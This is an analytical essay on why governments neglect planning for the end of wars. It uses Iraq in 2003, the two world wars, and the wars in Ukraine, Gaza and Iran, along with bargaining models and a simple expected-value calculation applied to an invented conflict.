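In late May 2002 the CIA began a series of exercises on what might follow Saddam's overthrow, and the risk of disorder in Baghdad kept coming up. Some Defense Department staff took part in the first, but their superiors in Rumsfeld's office found out, reprimanded them and told them not to go again. The ban still held in January 2003. Fallows concludes that Rumsfeld's officials had come to see postwar planning as an obstacle to war. The administration was choosing to go to war, so it had to persuade Congress and the public that the war was worth fighting, and a detailed look at the aftermath would make the burden seem greater.

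They were right that such work helped the other side of the argument. Gardiner told Fallows that he was really saying "we had to delay the war". People who doubted the need for war worried instead that preparing for the aftermath might make the invasion more likely.

In September 2002 Lawrence Lindsey, the chief White House economic adviser, told *The Wall Street Journal* that a war with Iraq and its aftermath might cost between $100 billion and $200 billion. By the end of the year the administration had forced him out. It may have had other reasons, but an unnamed official told *The Washington Post* that the remark showed Lindsey "just didn't get it". That December the budget director suggested $50 billion to $60 billion, and his spokesman immediately said that nobody could know the cost.

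The army could have given an estimate of the war's cost. When General Shinseki was preparing to testify to the Senate, a briefer reminded him that the cost was impossible to predict. Shinseki cut him off and listed what the army already knew, including how many troops were in the region, what it cost to feed them and what it would cost to bring them home. The general in charge of the army's budget then said he had worked out a number in the tens of billions of dollars. But when a senator asked Shinseki for the cost on 19 March, the first day of the war, he answered that it was probably "undefined at this point".

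Feith gave Fallows a more respectable reason for the silence, saying that Rumsfeld distrusted all predictions. Carafano also thinks that nobody can forecast with much confidence how many troops an occupation will need. In February Paul Wolfowitz told Congress that, with diplomacy still under way, it was "not a good time to publish highly suspect numerical estimates". But the administration's officials were willing to predict low costs. A month later Wolfowitz said that Iraq could finance its own reconstruction relatively soon, and in April the head of USAID put the American share of that work at $1.7 billion. In September Bush asked for $87 billion, though this covered military operations as well as rebuilding.

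### Victory disease

Success can lead a government to demand more, as Iklé observed, and its plans may not cover the new aims. Suppose Karsk had taken Velden's port in three weeks instead of nine. Its ministers would conclude that their army was better than they had thought and expect to take the next forty miles of coast easily. If Velden offered them a lease on the grain terminal, they might refuse it because they took the offer as a sign that Velden was about to collapse. The minister who had wanted only the lease would now seem timid. Karsk would then be fighting for a coast that its staff had no plan to govern.

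Soldiers call overconfidence after military success "victory disease". *Concluding Conflict*, an article by the army strategist James Micciche from about early 2024, quotes the strategic theorist Colin Gray's definition of it as an "extreme, almost euphoric, condition of overconfidence". From 425 BC Athens turned down several Spartan peace offers although it had achieved its war aims, and it eventually lost. The Japanese, who call the condition *senshoubyou*, overreached after their victories of 1941 and 1942. A recent success can also make leaders overconfident before a war, as when Hitler attacked the Soviet Union after defeating France.

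The claim that success distorts judgement is easier to make in hindsight. A government that does better than it expected has some grounds for asking for more, and in all these cases the side that did so later lost. To show that the claim is true, someone would also have to count the governments that raised their aims and got what they wanted.

Success can also affect a plan by changing who wins arguments. Just before the attacks of September 2001, officers were complaining to the newspapers about Rumsfeld, and his position looked insecure. The rapid defeat of the Taliban made him one of the most powerful people in the government. In November 2002 he went through the army's deployment plan for Iraq almost line by line, asking whether it needed particular units. The army's planners understood that they should think more along the lines of the Afghanistan campaign.

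### Incentives or psychology?

Tierney argues that several institutional explanations for the neglect are insufficient, including quarrels between departments and a lack of civilian expertise. He says they can't explain why a government prepared the opening of the Iraq war well and its ending badly. But a preference for combat, a handover between phases and a fear of frightening voters would each produce that pattern. Overconfidence about distant events would too, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which explanation is right.

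Comparing officials with different jobs is more useful. If incentives matter, their estimates of the same aftermath should vary with what they stand to gain or lose. The disagreement between Shinseki and Wolfowitz fits that pattern, since the army expected to be left in Iraq and Rumsfeld's office wanted a small, fast war. But Shinseki had also supervised the NATO force in Bosnia, so experience could explain the difference too. A better test would follow the same officials as they changed jobs and check whether their forecasts changed.

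Private papers could also help show whether an official was hiding the cost or sincerely expected an easy aftermath, since only an official hiding the cost should have a realistic estimate in his files. The army's budget office had such an estimate. Rumsfeld's office apparently had none for Phase IV, and Fallows argues that Bush's advisers must have believed in an easy occupation, because a bad one would obviously endanger his re-election. Both explanations may be true of the same people. Rumsfeld's officials kept their staff away from the CIA's exercises, and so avoided evidence that might have made them less confident.

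Wolfowitz's remark about Iraq paying for itself and USAID's figure of $1.7 billion both came after the invasion, when the government had less reason to fear that frankness would weaken the case for war. The timing fits sincere overconfidence somewhat better than deliberate understatement, although the administration still had a motive to understate costs because it had to ask Congress for money.

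After Pearl Harbor, the American government did not have to persuade the public to support the Second World War. Within months the army had opened a School of Military Government at the University of Virginia to prepare for the occupation of Germany and Japan. This suggests that the need to win public support affects whether governments plan for a war's ending. It also counts against the theory that planners are vague about distant events, because the occupation of Germany was still about three years away. The Joint Chiefs' reluctance to give up ships in the same war suggests that the military's preference for combat does not depend on political pressure.

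## Is it sometimes sensible to leave the ending open?

The psychological and political explanations both assume that a government makes a mistake when it leaves the end of a war vague. Some officials and scholars disagree. They argue that nobody can foresee how a war will end, that planners have more urgent work before the first battle, that a government can learn only by fighting what terms it can get, and that announcing terms early can do harm. Each argument is right about some wars, but none fits Iraq in 2003 very well.

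### Uncertainty

Douglas Feith defended the planning for Iraq on these grounds when Fallows interviewed him at the Pentagon in November 2003. He said that nobody would find a paper telling Rumsfeld, who distrusted predictions, what postwar Iraq would look like, and that Rumsfeld would have cut off anyone who tried to brief him that way. Feith thought good preparation meant being ready for whatever happened, and he found it preposterous to think that all would have been well if officials had followed some memo.

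Plenty of evidence shows that people forecast wars badly. According to the Quincy Institute's *Why Wars Are Easy to Start and Hard to End*, the French revolutionaries and the monarchies they fought all expected in 1792 to settle things in a battle or two, but the fighting went on for nearly a quarter-century. Saddam Hussein attacked Iran in 1980 because he thought its revolution had weakened it, but the war lasted eight years. Fitzsimmons (2018), in *Challenges in Using Scenario Planning for Defense Strategy*, notes that Lawrence Freedman and Colin Gray, two of the best-known scholars of strategy, each concluded that predictions about future war are usually wrong. It seems to follow that a government should spend its limited resources on the opening stages, which are relatively predictable, and stay free to adapt later. Tierney sets out this argument but goes on to reject it.

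However, the people who went to war in 1792 and 1980 misjudged the fighting as badly as they misjudged the ending, and no general staff stops planning campaigns because of such cases. Tierney also points out that if governments could not predict anything about how wars turn out, they would have no rational grounds for starting one.

Feith's own memoir, *War and Decision*, weakens his case. It describes a memo of 15 October 2002, which Feith nicknamed the "Parade of Horribles", in which Rumsfeld listed about thirty things that could go wrong in Iraq. In passages quoted on the book's website, under *Misconception 4*, Rumsfeld warned that stabilising the country might take eight to ten years instead of two to four, that Kurds, Sunnis and Shia might fight one another, and that Iraq might break into two or three pieces. Feith cites the memo as proof that officials did not expect an easy war. But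 if Rumsfeld could name these dangers five months before the invasion, it is hard to excuse the lack of preparation by saying that nobody could have foreseen them.

Feith could fairly reply that a list of thirty possible disasters is not a forecast. Rumsfeld also feared a wider Arab-Israeli war, which did not happen, and a planner reading the memo in 2002 could not have known which items to take seriously. Critics who quote only the accurate warnings are relying on hindsight. But the warnings about stabilisation were different, because anyone who defeated Saddam would then have to make sure that somebody governed Iraq. Fallows accepts that no single memo would have changed history, but he thinks the whole body of prewar work could have improved the odds.

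Rumsfeld also did not behave like someone who was unsure what would happen. A secretary of defense who doesn't know whether an occupation will take 30,000 troops or 300,000 has good reason to keep a reserve, but Rumsfeld and Tommy Franks stopped the reinforcements as soon as Baghdad fell. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2016), a study of Britain's 2010 defence review, found a similar inconsistency. The British planners rightly described the world as uncertain, yet they were overconfident about their ability to anticipate and prevent threats.

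### The claims of the first battle

Even a government that can foresee the aftermath may have better uses for its planners before the war begins. A plan for the occupation is wasted if the army loses, and if it wins, officials can plan the occupation later, when they know much more about the country they hold. The American planner who thought that only a fool would take resources from the fighting was making this argument. The argument is strongest when a war comes as a surprise. Tierney notes that few officials in Washington were thinking about Afghanistan on 10 September 2001, and three months later the United States was responsible for the country.

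Tierney replies that armed forces are too large and unwieldy to improvise the final stages of a war. The American military took years to adapt to the insurgency in Iraq. A government can put off a decision only if the things it will need are still available when it decides. In the invented war, Karsk's cabinet can wait until the ninth week to choose between policing Velden's port with its own troops and hiring townspeople, but only if it has trained military police by then.

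Much of the work of preparing for a war's end also takes nothing away from the fighting. In 1995, while diplomats at Dayton were still negotiating an end to the war in the Balkans, World Bank officials were there to arrange loans for the new governments. In May 2002, Congress authorised $5 million for the State Department's Future of Iraq project. Its director, Thomas Warrick, said he was nervous that the administration would invade and then ask the State Department the day after, "Now what?" The argument that preparation diverts resources from the fighting is much stronger for trucks and soldiers, since a battalion that is guarding a power station can't also be attacking.

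### What fighting reveals

The third argument comes from the bargaining model of war, in which fighting is a costly way of settling a dispute that could have been settled by negotiation. *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?* (Johnson 2026) traces the model to the economist Thomas Schelling in the 1960s and the political scientist James Fearon in the 1990s. The main puzzle is why the two sides don't agree on the likely result in advance and avoid the war. One answer is that they disagree about who would win.

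Suppose Karsk and Velden could divide the income from Velden's port, worth 100, in any proportion, and a war would cost each of them 10. Karsk thinks it has an 80 percent chance of taking the port. It expects to get 80 from a war, less 10, so it will refuse any offer below 70. Velden puts Karsk's chance at only 40 percent. It expects to keep 60, less 10, so it will give up no more than 50. No division satisfies both, so they fight.

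After some weeks of fighting, both sides put Karsk's chance of winning at 75 percent. If each would lose another 10 by fighting on, Karsk will now accept anything above 65 and Velden will give up as much as 85, so they can make peace anywhere in that range. An official in Karsk who drafted the treaty before the war could not have known the range. He might have asked for so much that the war lasted longer, or so little that he gave away what the army was about to win.

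Min reports in *Words of War* that two-thirds of the conflicts between states in the last two centuries ended in a negotiated agreement. If the terms depend on what the fighting reveals, then in most wars a government that fixes them beforehand has to guess what they should be.

In his 2009 book, also called *How Wars End*, the political scientist Dan Reiter tries to explain why some wars go on long after both sides have learned who is stronger. He argues that governments decide when to stop on the basis of information and distrust. Information works as it does in the example. Distrust matters because a peace is worth little if the enemy will break it once he has recovered. A government that expects this may fight on, despite its losses and its own doubts about winning, until it can occupy the enemy's country or replace his government. On the book website Rorotoko, Reiter gives the example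 of Winston Churchill in May 1940, when France was falling and Lord Halifax urged him to negotiate. Churchill refused because he expected Hitler to demand the British navy and the colonies, which would have left Britain at Hitler's mercy.

Churchill's decision to fight on in May 1940 is probably the best example of when it is sensible to leave the ending open. He could not have said how Britain was going to win, and he was still right to fight. But Hitler had left him with two bad options. George W. Bush could have chosen not to invade Iraq, so he had more reason to ask how the war would end before he started it.

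Reiter's theory weakens the case for leaving the ending open in wars like the one in Iraq. The Bush administration argued in 2002 that it could not trust hostile regimes to keep their promises about weapons and terrorism, and it decided to remove one. A government that fights for this reason does not need to learn from the fighting what terms the enemy will accept, because it does not intend to offer any. It knows before the war starts that if it wins, it will have to run the country or find someone who can. By Reiter's count, about a quarter of wars between 1815 and 1992 ended in conquest or an imposed change of regime. Reiter warns that the victor in such a war may then face a costly insurgency.

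Reiter's theory also has gaps. In his review of the book, Slantchev asked why most wars stay limited if only total victory reliably ends distrust. Reiter argues that a government may stop short of total victory because it loses hope of winning, fears rising costs, captures territory that makes the enemy less dangerous, or finds an outside power to guarantee the peace. Slantchev thought it unclear why anyone had to fight to obtain these things. He also knew of no evidence for Reiter's claim that the Americans held out against returning all prisoners in Korea because they feared strengthening the communist armies.

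Fighting may also reveal less than it does in the simple model. Fearon (2007) observes in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* that in nearly every war the two sides go through long periods without exchanging serious offers. In his model, a government makes offers to a rebel group but cannot commit to them. Rebels who accept a poor offer show that they are weak, which gives the government a reason to offer less. Rebels may therefore refuse such offers, so the government learns little about the terms they would take.

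A government can prepare for the end of a war without knowing the terms. Karsk's staff could not have predicted whether they would end up with the port, a lease on the grain terminal or nothing, but they could have worked out what each outcome would require. Both the port and the lease, for example, would have required someone to pay the dockers.

### The harm in stating an aim

Allies who agree about beating an enemy may not agree about what comes next, so asking them to settle it during the war can break up the alliance. People often defend Franklin Roosevelt's habit of postponing questions about the postwar settlement on these grounds. Announcing an aim can also make the enemy fight harder if he finds it unacceptable, and can make it hard for the government to abandon that aim later, which Fearon calls "tying hands".

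Harry Truman's policy on prisoners in Korea shows how a public commitment can trap a leader. Slantchev reports the political scientist Elizabeth Stanley's finding that Truman made voluntary repatriation a public issue without thinking through how the communists would react. American politics then made it very hard for him to back down. If he had kept the idea private, he might have been able to trade it away.

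Abraham Lincoln, by contrast, gained from stating an aim publicly. His Emancipation Proclamation of 1863 committed him to ending slavery in the Confederacy, and it strengthened his army by encouraging black men to fight for the Union. By the summer of 1864, northern support for the war was collapsing, and Reiter thinks Lincoln was sure to lose the November election unless he made peace and gave up the proclamation. Lincoln refused, partly because he feared that going back on it would encourage the southern states to break any agreement. The capture of Atlanta in September saved his re-election. The proclamation may also have made the Confederates more determined to fight on, since they rejected Lincoln's terms in February 1865, when they had clearly lost. Stating an aim can therefore help or hurt, and a government has to judge which is more likely in its own war.

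This argument supports keeping quiet about the ending, but a government can still plan for it in private. Truman announced an aim before he had thought about where it would lead, and more private planning might have prevented that mistake. However, fewer people see a secret plan, so fewer can object to it, and it is more likely to go untested.

### Strategy without an end state

Everett Dolman, an American strategic theorist, objects to planning for an end at all. In *Pure Strategy*, he tells strategists to discard the concept of victory. He argues that battles and campaigns have winners, but states go on dealing with each other afterwards, so a strategist should aim for "continuing advantage". The Australian Army's professional website, The Cove, quotes him as saying that in strategy there is "no so-called end state". Under Karsk's settlement, for example, the lease on the grain terminal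 runs out after thirty years, and the two countries will then have to bargain again.

Dolman is right that "end state" can mislead if officials take it to mean a date when the problem will be over. But his argument does not excuse ignoring the aftermath. The leader he admires in *Pure Strategy* is Stalin, who in his account stopped worrying about military victory by the end of 1943 and began working for political dominance after the war. Stalin pushed for Berlin because he thought holding it would let him redraw the map of Europe. If the contest never ends, what happens after the fighting matters more, and a government has to think about it sooner. PolicyEd, the Hoover Institution's teaching website, also calls strategy a process rather than an endpoint, but adds that the process has to begin with defined political ends.

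### When is preparing worth the cost?

A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *p* be the chance that the aftermath arrives, *q* the chance that the plan fits it, *L* the loss that a fitting plan would avoid and *c* the cost of preparing. If a plan that doesn't fit does no good and no harm, a government should prepare when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose Karsk's generals are 90 percent sure of taking the port, but their plan for running it has only a 30 percent chance of fitting what they find there. If the plan fits, it avoids a loss of 100. Preparing it costs 5. The expected benefit of preparing is 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 = 27, more than five times the cost, even though the plan will probably be wrong.

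A victory has an aftermath only if the army wins, so confidence in winning raises *p*. Preparing would be worth 15 if the generals gave themselves an even chance, but at 90 percent it is worth 27. A general who promises the cabinet an almost certain victory is also telling it that Karsk will almost certainly have a port to run, so he can't dismiss the aftermath as something that may never happen.

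The general can still claim that the aftermath will be easy, meaning that *L* is small. This was closer to what Rumsfeld's officials believed. But even if the chance of trouble is only one in five, the expected loss is 20 and preparing is worth 5.4, slightly more than it costs. He would have to be more than about 81 percent sure of an easy aftermath to justify saving the money.

The case for leaving the ending open is stronger when the plan is unlikely to fit or preparation is expensive. The results below use *p* = 0.9 and *L* = 100.

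| Chance the plan fits (*q*) | Value of preparing | Worth a cost of 5? | Worth a cost of 20? | Worth a cost of 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | No | No | No |
| 0.1 | 9 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.3 | 27 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.6 | 54 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If planning uses up 5, the argument from uncertainty holds only when the plan has less than about a one in eighteen chance of fitting. The argument about the first battle can hold even when the plan is much more likely to fit, because taking troops and trucks from the attack may reduce the chance of winning. Suppose victory is worth 500 to Karsk even if it then runs the port badly, and moving the trucks lowers its chance of winning from 90 to 85 percent. That lowers the expected value of the attack by 25, and planning uses up another 5. Preparing now brings an expected gain of only 25.5 against a loss of 30, so the general is right to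 keep his trucks.

Real figures for Iraq are hard to put into the formula, but the Future of Iraq studies cost only $5 million, while Tierney says the failure to prepare cost hundreds of billions. If the studies could have avoided a loss of just $1 billion, they needed only about a one in 180 chance of fitting to justify their cost. Acting on them would have taken soldiers and far more money, so this argument supports doing the studies and reading them, but it does not settle how many troops to send.

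### Blueprints, contingency plans and capacity

The formula leaves out the harm a plan can do when it doesn't fit the situation, since officials may cling to it or ignore evidence against it. In the first example, if such a plan did 35 units of damage, preparing would no longer be worthwhile. This is a serious objection to a fixed blueprint, meaning a single sequence of steps towards a single expected result. Jay Garner's plan for the Iraqi ministries was a blueprint, and it was of little use once looters had wrecked them.

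A contingency plan sets out what to do if a particular thing happens, and a government can write several. Karsk could have one plan in case the dockers come to work and another in case they strike. Prepared capacity consists of people, equipment and money that would be useful in many situations, so officials can decide how to use them after seeing what happens. A battalion of military police would help Karsk in a strike or a riot, while its new customs code would help only if the port was open.

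Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, argues for capacity in a related field, buying weapons. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011) describes how the Pentagon designed armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union and then had to use them in Iraq, where the tanks burned too much fuel and were vulnerable to roadside bombs. He concludes that planners should keep trying to improve their foresight but assume it will fail. He recommends that they buy adaptable equipment, put off some decisions, and speed up production so that they can respond to surprises. He thinks planning for a range of scenarios is good practice but won't prevent failure, because what happens may not be in any of them. *Seven Lessons Learned from the Fog of Peace* (Imlay and Toft, 2006) also recommends staying flexible and constantly questioning assumptions.

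Flexibility is easy to recommend but often expensive to provide. Danzig complains that one American military forecast called prediction impossible, said that forces must be "adaptable", and then made predictions anyway. Being ready for whatever turned up in Iraq, as Feith put it, would have required uncommitted troops, police trainers and money. In Karsk's case, suppose such a reserve costs 20 and has a 60 percent chance of being useful, while the blueprint costs 5 and has a 30 percent chance. If either would avoid a loss of 90 when useful, the reserve is worth 34 after costs and the blueprint 22. If the reserve has only a 40 percent chance of being useful, its value falls to 16, and Karsk would do better with the blueprint as long as a wrong one did little damage.

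## Is the neglect as general as Iklé and Rose say?

In both world wars, the American government assigned scholars and officers to plan the peace long before it had won. These are the best-known counterexamples to Iklé and Rose's claim, and they come from the country Rose criticises.

### Wilson's Inquiry

In September 1917, five months after the United States entered the First World War, President Wilson asked his adviser Edward House to gather experts who could prepare for a peace conference. The group became known as the Inquiry. Sidney Mezes, a philosopher who ran the City College of New York, directed it, and the journalist Walter Lippmann was its secretary. About 150 people, mostly academics, worked for it over the next year or so and wrote nearly 2,000 reports on borders, populations and resources.

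When Wilson wrote the Fourteen Points, the war aims he announced on 8 January 1918, he drew on a memorandum they had sent him in December 1917. About twenty of them sailed with him to the Paris peace conference in December 1918.

The Inquiry was a serious effort, but its members were not always experts in their subjects. The United States had few scholars of the modern Middle East, so a Princeton historian of the Crusades led the work on that region. The members also thought much more about which borders would be just than about how Wilson would get anyone to accept them. Wilson left the terms of the armistice to the generals, and the Senate refused to ratify the peace treaty in 1919 and again in 1920. The Inquiry refutes the claim that nobody planned, but it fits Rose's explanation quite well, because the people who designed the settlement had no say in how the fighting ended.

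### Planning for Germany and Japan

Planning for the peace started earlier in the Second World War and involved many more people. Secretary of State Cordell Hull set up a committee on postwar problems in January 1940, almost two years before Pearl Harbor, and a larger one first met in February 1942. The army opened its School of Military Government that spring. In March 1943 the War Department created a Civil Affairs Division to oversee the government of occupied areas, and the army later sent officers to courses at Yale, Harvard, Chicago and other universities.

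A State Department group was studying postwar Japan by late 1942, nearly three years before Japan surrendered. In December 1944 the State, War and Navy Departments formed a joint committee to settle their differences over occupation policy. Jay Garner, who led the first American postwar administration in Iraq in 2003, would have benefited from similar preparation.

Some of these plans were unfinished when the army needed them, and others did not fit the circumstances. In August 1944 Roosevelt objected that a draft handbook for governing Germany was too lenient. His cabinet then fought over a proposal by Henry Morgenthau, the treasury secretary, to strip Germany of its heavy industry. In October Roosevelt told Hull that he disliked "making detailed plans for a country which we do not yet occupy". The army did not get its directive for Germany until the spring of 1945.

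In Japan, General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters had drafted proclamations for direct military rule. The Japanese foreign minister objected on 3 September 1945, the day after the surrender ceremony, and MacArthur agreed to govern through the Japanese cabinet instead. He could change the plan that quickly because he had trained staff, a policy from Washington and several hundred thousand troops on the way. These resources are closer to the prepared capacity that Danzig recommends than to a blueprint.

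Planning was probably only part of why the two occupations went well. Germany and Japan had surrendered completely, and the United States had about 1.6 million soldiers in Germany when the war there ended. With that many troops, the army could recover from mistakes that would have ruined Garner's office of 151 people.

### Rose's reply about Moscow

Rose replies that American officials planned how to run the defeated countries but ignored the likely break with Moscow. This was a serious omission, because the quarrel with the Soviet Union did more to determine Germany's future than anything in the army's handbooks, and within four years the country was split into two states.

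The usual defence of Roosevelt, that he had to hold the alliance together, has some force here. He needed Stalin against Germany and wanted him to join the war against Japan. If Stalin had learned that the Americans were planning for a hostile Soviet Union, he might have made a separate peace or taken more of Europe while he could. Nobody can show that he would have done either, but Roosevelt had good reason not to risk it.

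This defence works better for the large question than for the small ones. The Allies agreed in 1944 to divide Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone, but did not write down how the Western powers would reach it by road or rail. In June 1945 the American general Lucius Clay accepted an oral assurance from the Soviet commander, Georgy Zhukov. That November the four powers agreed in writing on air corridors, but on no other routes. When Stalin closed the roads and railways in 1948, the West had to supply the city by air. Asking for a written agreement on trains would hardly have broken the alliance. Such an agreement might not have stopped Stalin, but he would have had to break it in public.

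Both sides agree that the Americans planned a great deal during the Second World War. Rose faults them for leaving out the most important contingency, which holds them to a much higher standard than having any plan at all. By that standard, nearly every government in history has neglected the end of its wars.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

We can test Iklé and Rose's claim on three recent wars that neither book covers. For each war, we can ask what ending the government stated at the start, whom it assigned to bring that ending about, and what has happened since.

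When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, he said that Russia would "demilitarise and denazify" the country and had no plans to occupy it. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence institute, concluded that November that Russia had meant to overrun Ukraine in about ten days, occupy it, and be ready to annex it by August. Russia's security services were to control the population, and had sorted Ukrainians into people to kill, people to intimidate, people who might be persuaded to cooperate and people who would help willingly. A Ukrainian general co-wrote the study and the Russian files are closed, so the details may be wrong.

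If RUSI is broadly right, Russia had thought about the aftermath in more detail than the United States had before invading Iraq, and had given a particular organisation the job. But the plan was untested, and it depended entirely on the Ukrainian government collapsing and most Ukrainians staying passive. Putin kept the decision so secret that many Russian officers learned of the invasion only shortly before it began, which left hardly anyone in a position to object.

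Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits the pattern Iklé described. Putin failed to get what he first wanted, and his army withdrew from around Kyiv within six weeks. That September, he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions that his troops did not fully control. This made a compromise harder, because Russia's constitution now lists the four regions as Russian territory.

The war in Ukraine was still going on in November 2026. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026), drawing on a report in *The Economist*, says the latest American plan would create a demilitarized zone in the eastern region that both sides claim. Under the plan, Ukraine would give up joining NATO in return for investment and European Union membership, and Russia would get sanctions relief. Kyiv refused to surrender territory, and Putin insisted that Donbas had always been Russian.

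Talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November produced a large prisoner exchange, but the two sides could not agree on who held which parts of Donbas (Vivdych, *Russia claimed in Abu Dhabi to hold Donbas land Ukraine controls*, 2026). President Zelensky said that the Americans had confirmed Ukraine's version. Washington then made a further proposal about Donetsk and Luhansk, the two provinces of Donbas, and Zelensky said nobody had raised it before (The Irish Times, *Ukraine Donbas ask signals potential shift in Washington’s negotiation tactics*, 2026). American and European intelligence officials expected Putin to keep fighting until at least the end of the winter (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Putin plans to continue war against Ukraine until at least spring 2027*, citing *The New York Times*).

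The bargaining model does not easily explain why, after nearly five years of fighting, Russia and Ukraine were still disputing facts that should be clear from a map. Perhaps Russia's negotiators knew the true position and were bluffing, but in that case the talks were revealing very little.

### The day after in Gaza

Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. The Israeli government said in response that it would destroy Hamas's ability to fight and to govern Gaza, and bring home the hostages Hamas had taken. On 20 October the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, described a last phase in which Israel would create a new "security regime" in Gaza and give up responsibility for daily life there. So the government did state an ending of sorts, but it did not say who would govern two million people once Hamas was gone.

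Ministers argued about this for more than a year. In January 2024 Gallant proposed that Palestinians without ties to Hamas run the territory, with help from a multinational force. In February the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, circulated a short document that would keep Israel in charge of security indefinitely and leave civil affairs to unnamed local officials. In May Gallant publicly demanded that Netanyahu rule out Israeli military government of Gaza. Benny Gantz, another member of the war cabinet, resigned in June after Netanyahu ignored his deadline for a plan. Netanyahu dismissed Gallant in November.

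Netanyahu argued that talk of the day after meant nothing while Hamas was intact, because nobody else would dare to govern Gaza. This is the argument for winning the first battle, and he had a point, since Hamas could kill anyone who volunteered. His critics replied that Hamas kept returning to areas the army had cleared because no one else was there to govern them. If they were right, Israel could not defeat Hamas first and choose its successor later.

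Netanyahu also had a political reason to wait. His far-right partners wanted Israel to keep Gaza and resettle it, while the United States and Arab governments wanted a role for the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank. Any clear plan would have lost him the support of either his coalition or his allies. The ministers and generals who pressed him for a plan had seen the problem, so psychological distance does little to explain why Israel had none.

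Outsiders eventually supplied the plan. The United States proposed that Hamas disarm, a committee of Palestinian technocrats run Gaza and an International Stabilization Force keep order. A ceasefire followed in October 2025, by which time the war had killed more than 67,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry. President Trump chairs the Board of Peace, which oversees the plan.

More than a year later, most of that work had not begun. At the end of November 2026, Israel's caretaker government authorised an "initial pilot" deployment of the force (AFP, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace backed peacekeepers to enter Gaza in January, sources say* gives January as the earliest date for foreign troops to arrive. The Jerusalem Post's *Board of Peace seeks to accelerate Gaza plan* reports that the board was still asking Israel to let future Gazan policemen travel to Egypt for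 training and return.

The Gaza plan names a body for nearly every task, so it is hard to call it neglectful. It has stalled because it needs the consent of two enemies who each want the other to move first. On 30 November the Board of Peace's envoy, Nickolay Mladenov, told the UN Security Council that both Hamas and Israel were to blame for the delays (Naharnet, *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan*, 2026). The same day, Hamas said it remained committed to a disarmament framework the board had published in July, and accused Israel of violating the ceasefire (DeCamp, *Hamas Says It’s Committed to US-Backed Disarmament Proposal*, 2026).

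### The American war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Trump's address, which Associated Press' *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’* (2026) prints in full, gave specific military aims. American forces would destroy Iran's missiles, its missile industry and its navy, stop its allied militias from attacking Americans, and make sure it never got a nuclear weapon. He was much vaguer about politics. He told Iranians to stay indoors during the bombing and added, "When we are finished, take over your government."

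The administration was divided on whether it wanted a new government in Tehran. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the war was not aimed at regime change, while Trump said he would like to see it. American intelligence analysts had judged regime change unlikely in either a short or a long war (Fortune, 2026). In the first week, Trump also said he needed to be directly involved in choosing Iran's next leader (Myre, 2026, *Trump's Iran endgame unclear as he weighs quick exit against losing leverage*).

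Nobody seems to have had the job of preparing for the aftermath. Four officials who had attended briefings on the attacks told The Intercept (2026) that the administration had no plan for it, and one summed up its thinking about postwar Iran as "Whatever." The officials spoke anonymously and opposed the war. But Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, who had broadly supported the campaign, also complained of "no joint plan" for ending it, according to Fortune (2026).

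Douglas Feith, who had helped plan the Iraq war, defended Trump's policy in March. In *What Comes Next in Iran?*, he argued that it might be serious even though no one could say who would run Iran. The Iranians might overthrow the regime. If they didn't, its surviving leaders would be much weaker and might ask for terms. If those leaders stayed hostile, Trump could bomb them again. George W. Bush had felt responsible for preventing chaos in the countries he invaded, but Trump did not. Feith admitted that Iran could fall into civil war, and he saw "no indication" that officials were drawing up plans for what might go wrong.

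This is the most coherent defence of leaving the ending open in any of the three wars. A government that does not intend to occupy a country needs fewer military police. But Feith's outcomes leave out Iran's effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the outcome that has given Washington the most trouble. About a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas passes through the strait. For decades Iran had threatened to close it, so officials could have prepared for this without predicting anything about Iranian politics.

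By June, reopening the strait had become an American war aim, although it was open when the war began. Price (2026), in *As officials again say Iran war could soon end*, counts seven objectives that the administration had named at various times while maintaining that its aims were clear and had never changed. By most accounts the bombing had badly damaged Iran's forces, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio put the losses in its arms industry at 80 to 90 percent. But Iran could still fire missiles at its neighbours, and about 970 pounds of enriched uranium probably lay under the bombed nuclear sites.

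Trump signed an interim agreement with Iran on 17 June. It waived sanctions on Iranian oil and called on Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Analysts quoted in Reuters' *Explainer-Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) thought its wording was vague on key points. The two governments left the future of the nuclear programme to later talks.

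The agreement collapsed within a month, largely over one clause about the strait. Iran had promised to arrange safe passage for merchant ships "with no charge for 60 days only". Iran took this to mean that it could manage the traffic and perhaps charge tolls afterwards, as Krauss explains in *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (2026). The Americans said the strait had to be open and free, as before the war. Iran attacked ships, and the United States resumed its airstrikes. When the sixty days ran out in August, there was no sign that detailed nuclear talks had begun, according to WTOP News' *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring* (2026).

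In July Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *How Does the Iran War End?* (2026) that Trump could escalate, back down or let the stalemate continue, and that all three choices were unattractive. He thought the stalemate was hardening, and it has lasted. On 4 December Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Trump argued that his blockade of Iranian ports was working so well that he needed neither a deal nor more bombing. The US military said it had guided more than 4,000 merchant ships out of the Gulf in recent months. Trump may yet get better terms by waiting, but the navy is now escorting ships through a waterway where they needed no escorts in February.

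### Which wars get studied

Governments in Moscow, Jerusalem and Washington all went to war without a workable answer to what would follow, so the neglect is not limited to Americans. But these are three of the most prominent wars of the decade, and people follow them closely because they have gone on so long. A small war that ended tidily would not have come to mind. The same selection bias affects Iklé's and Rose's books.

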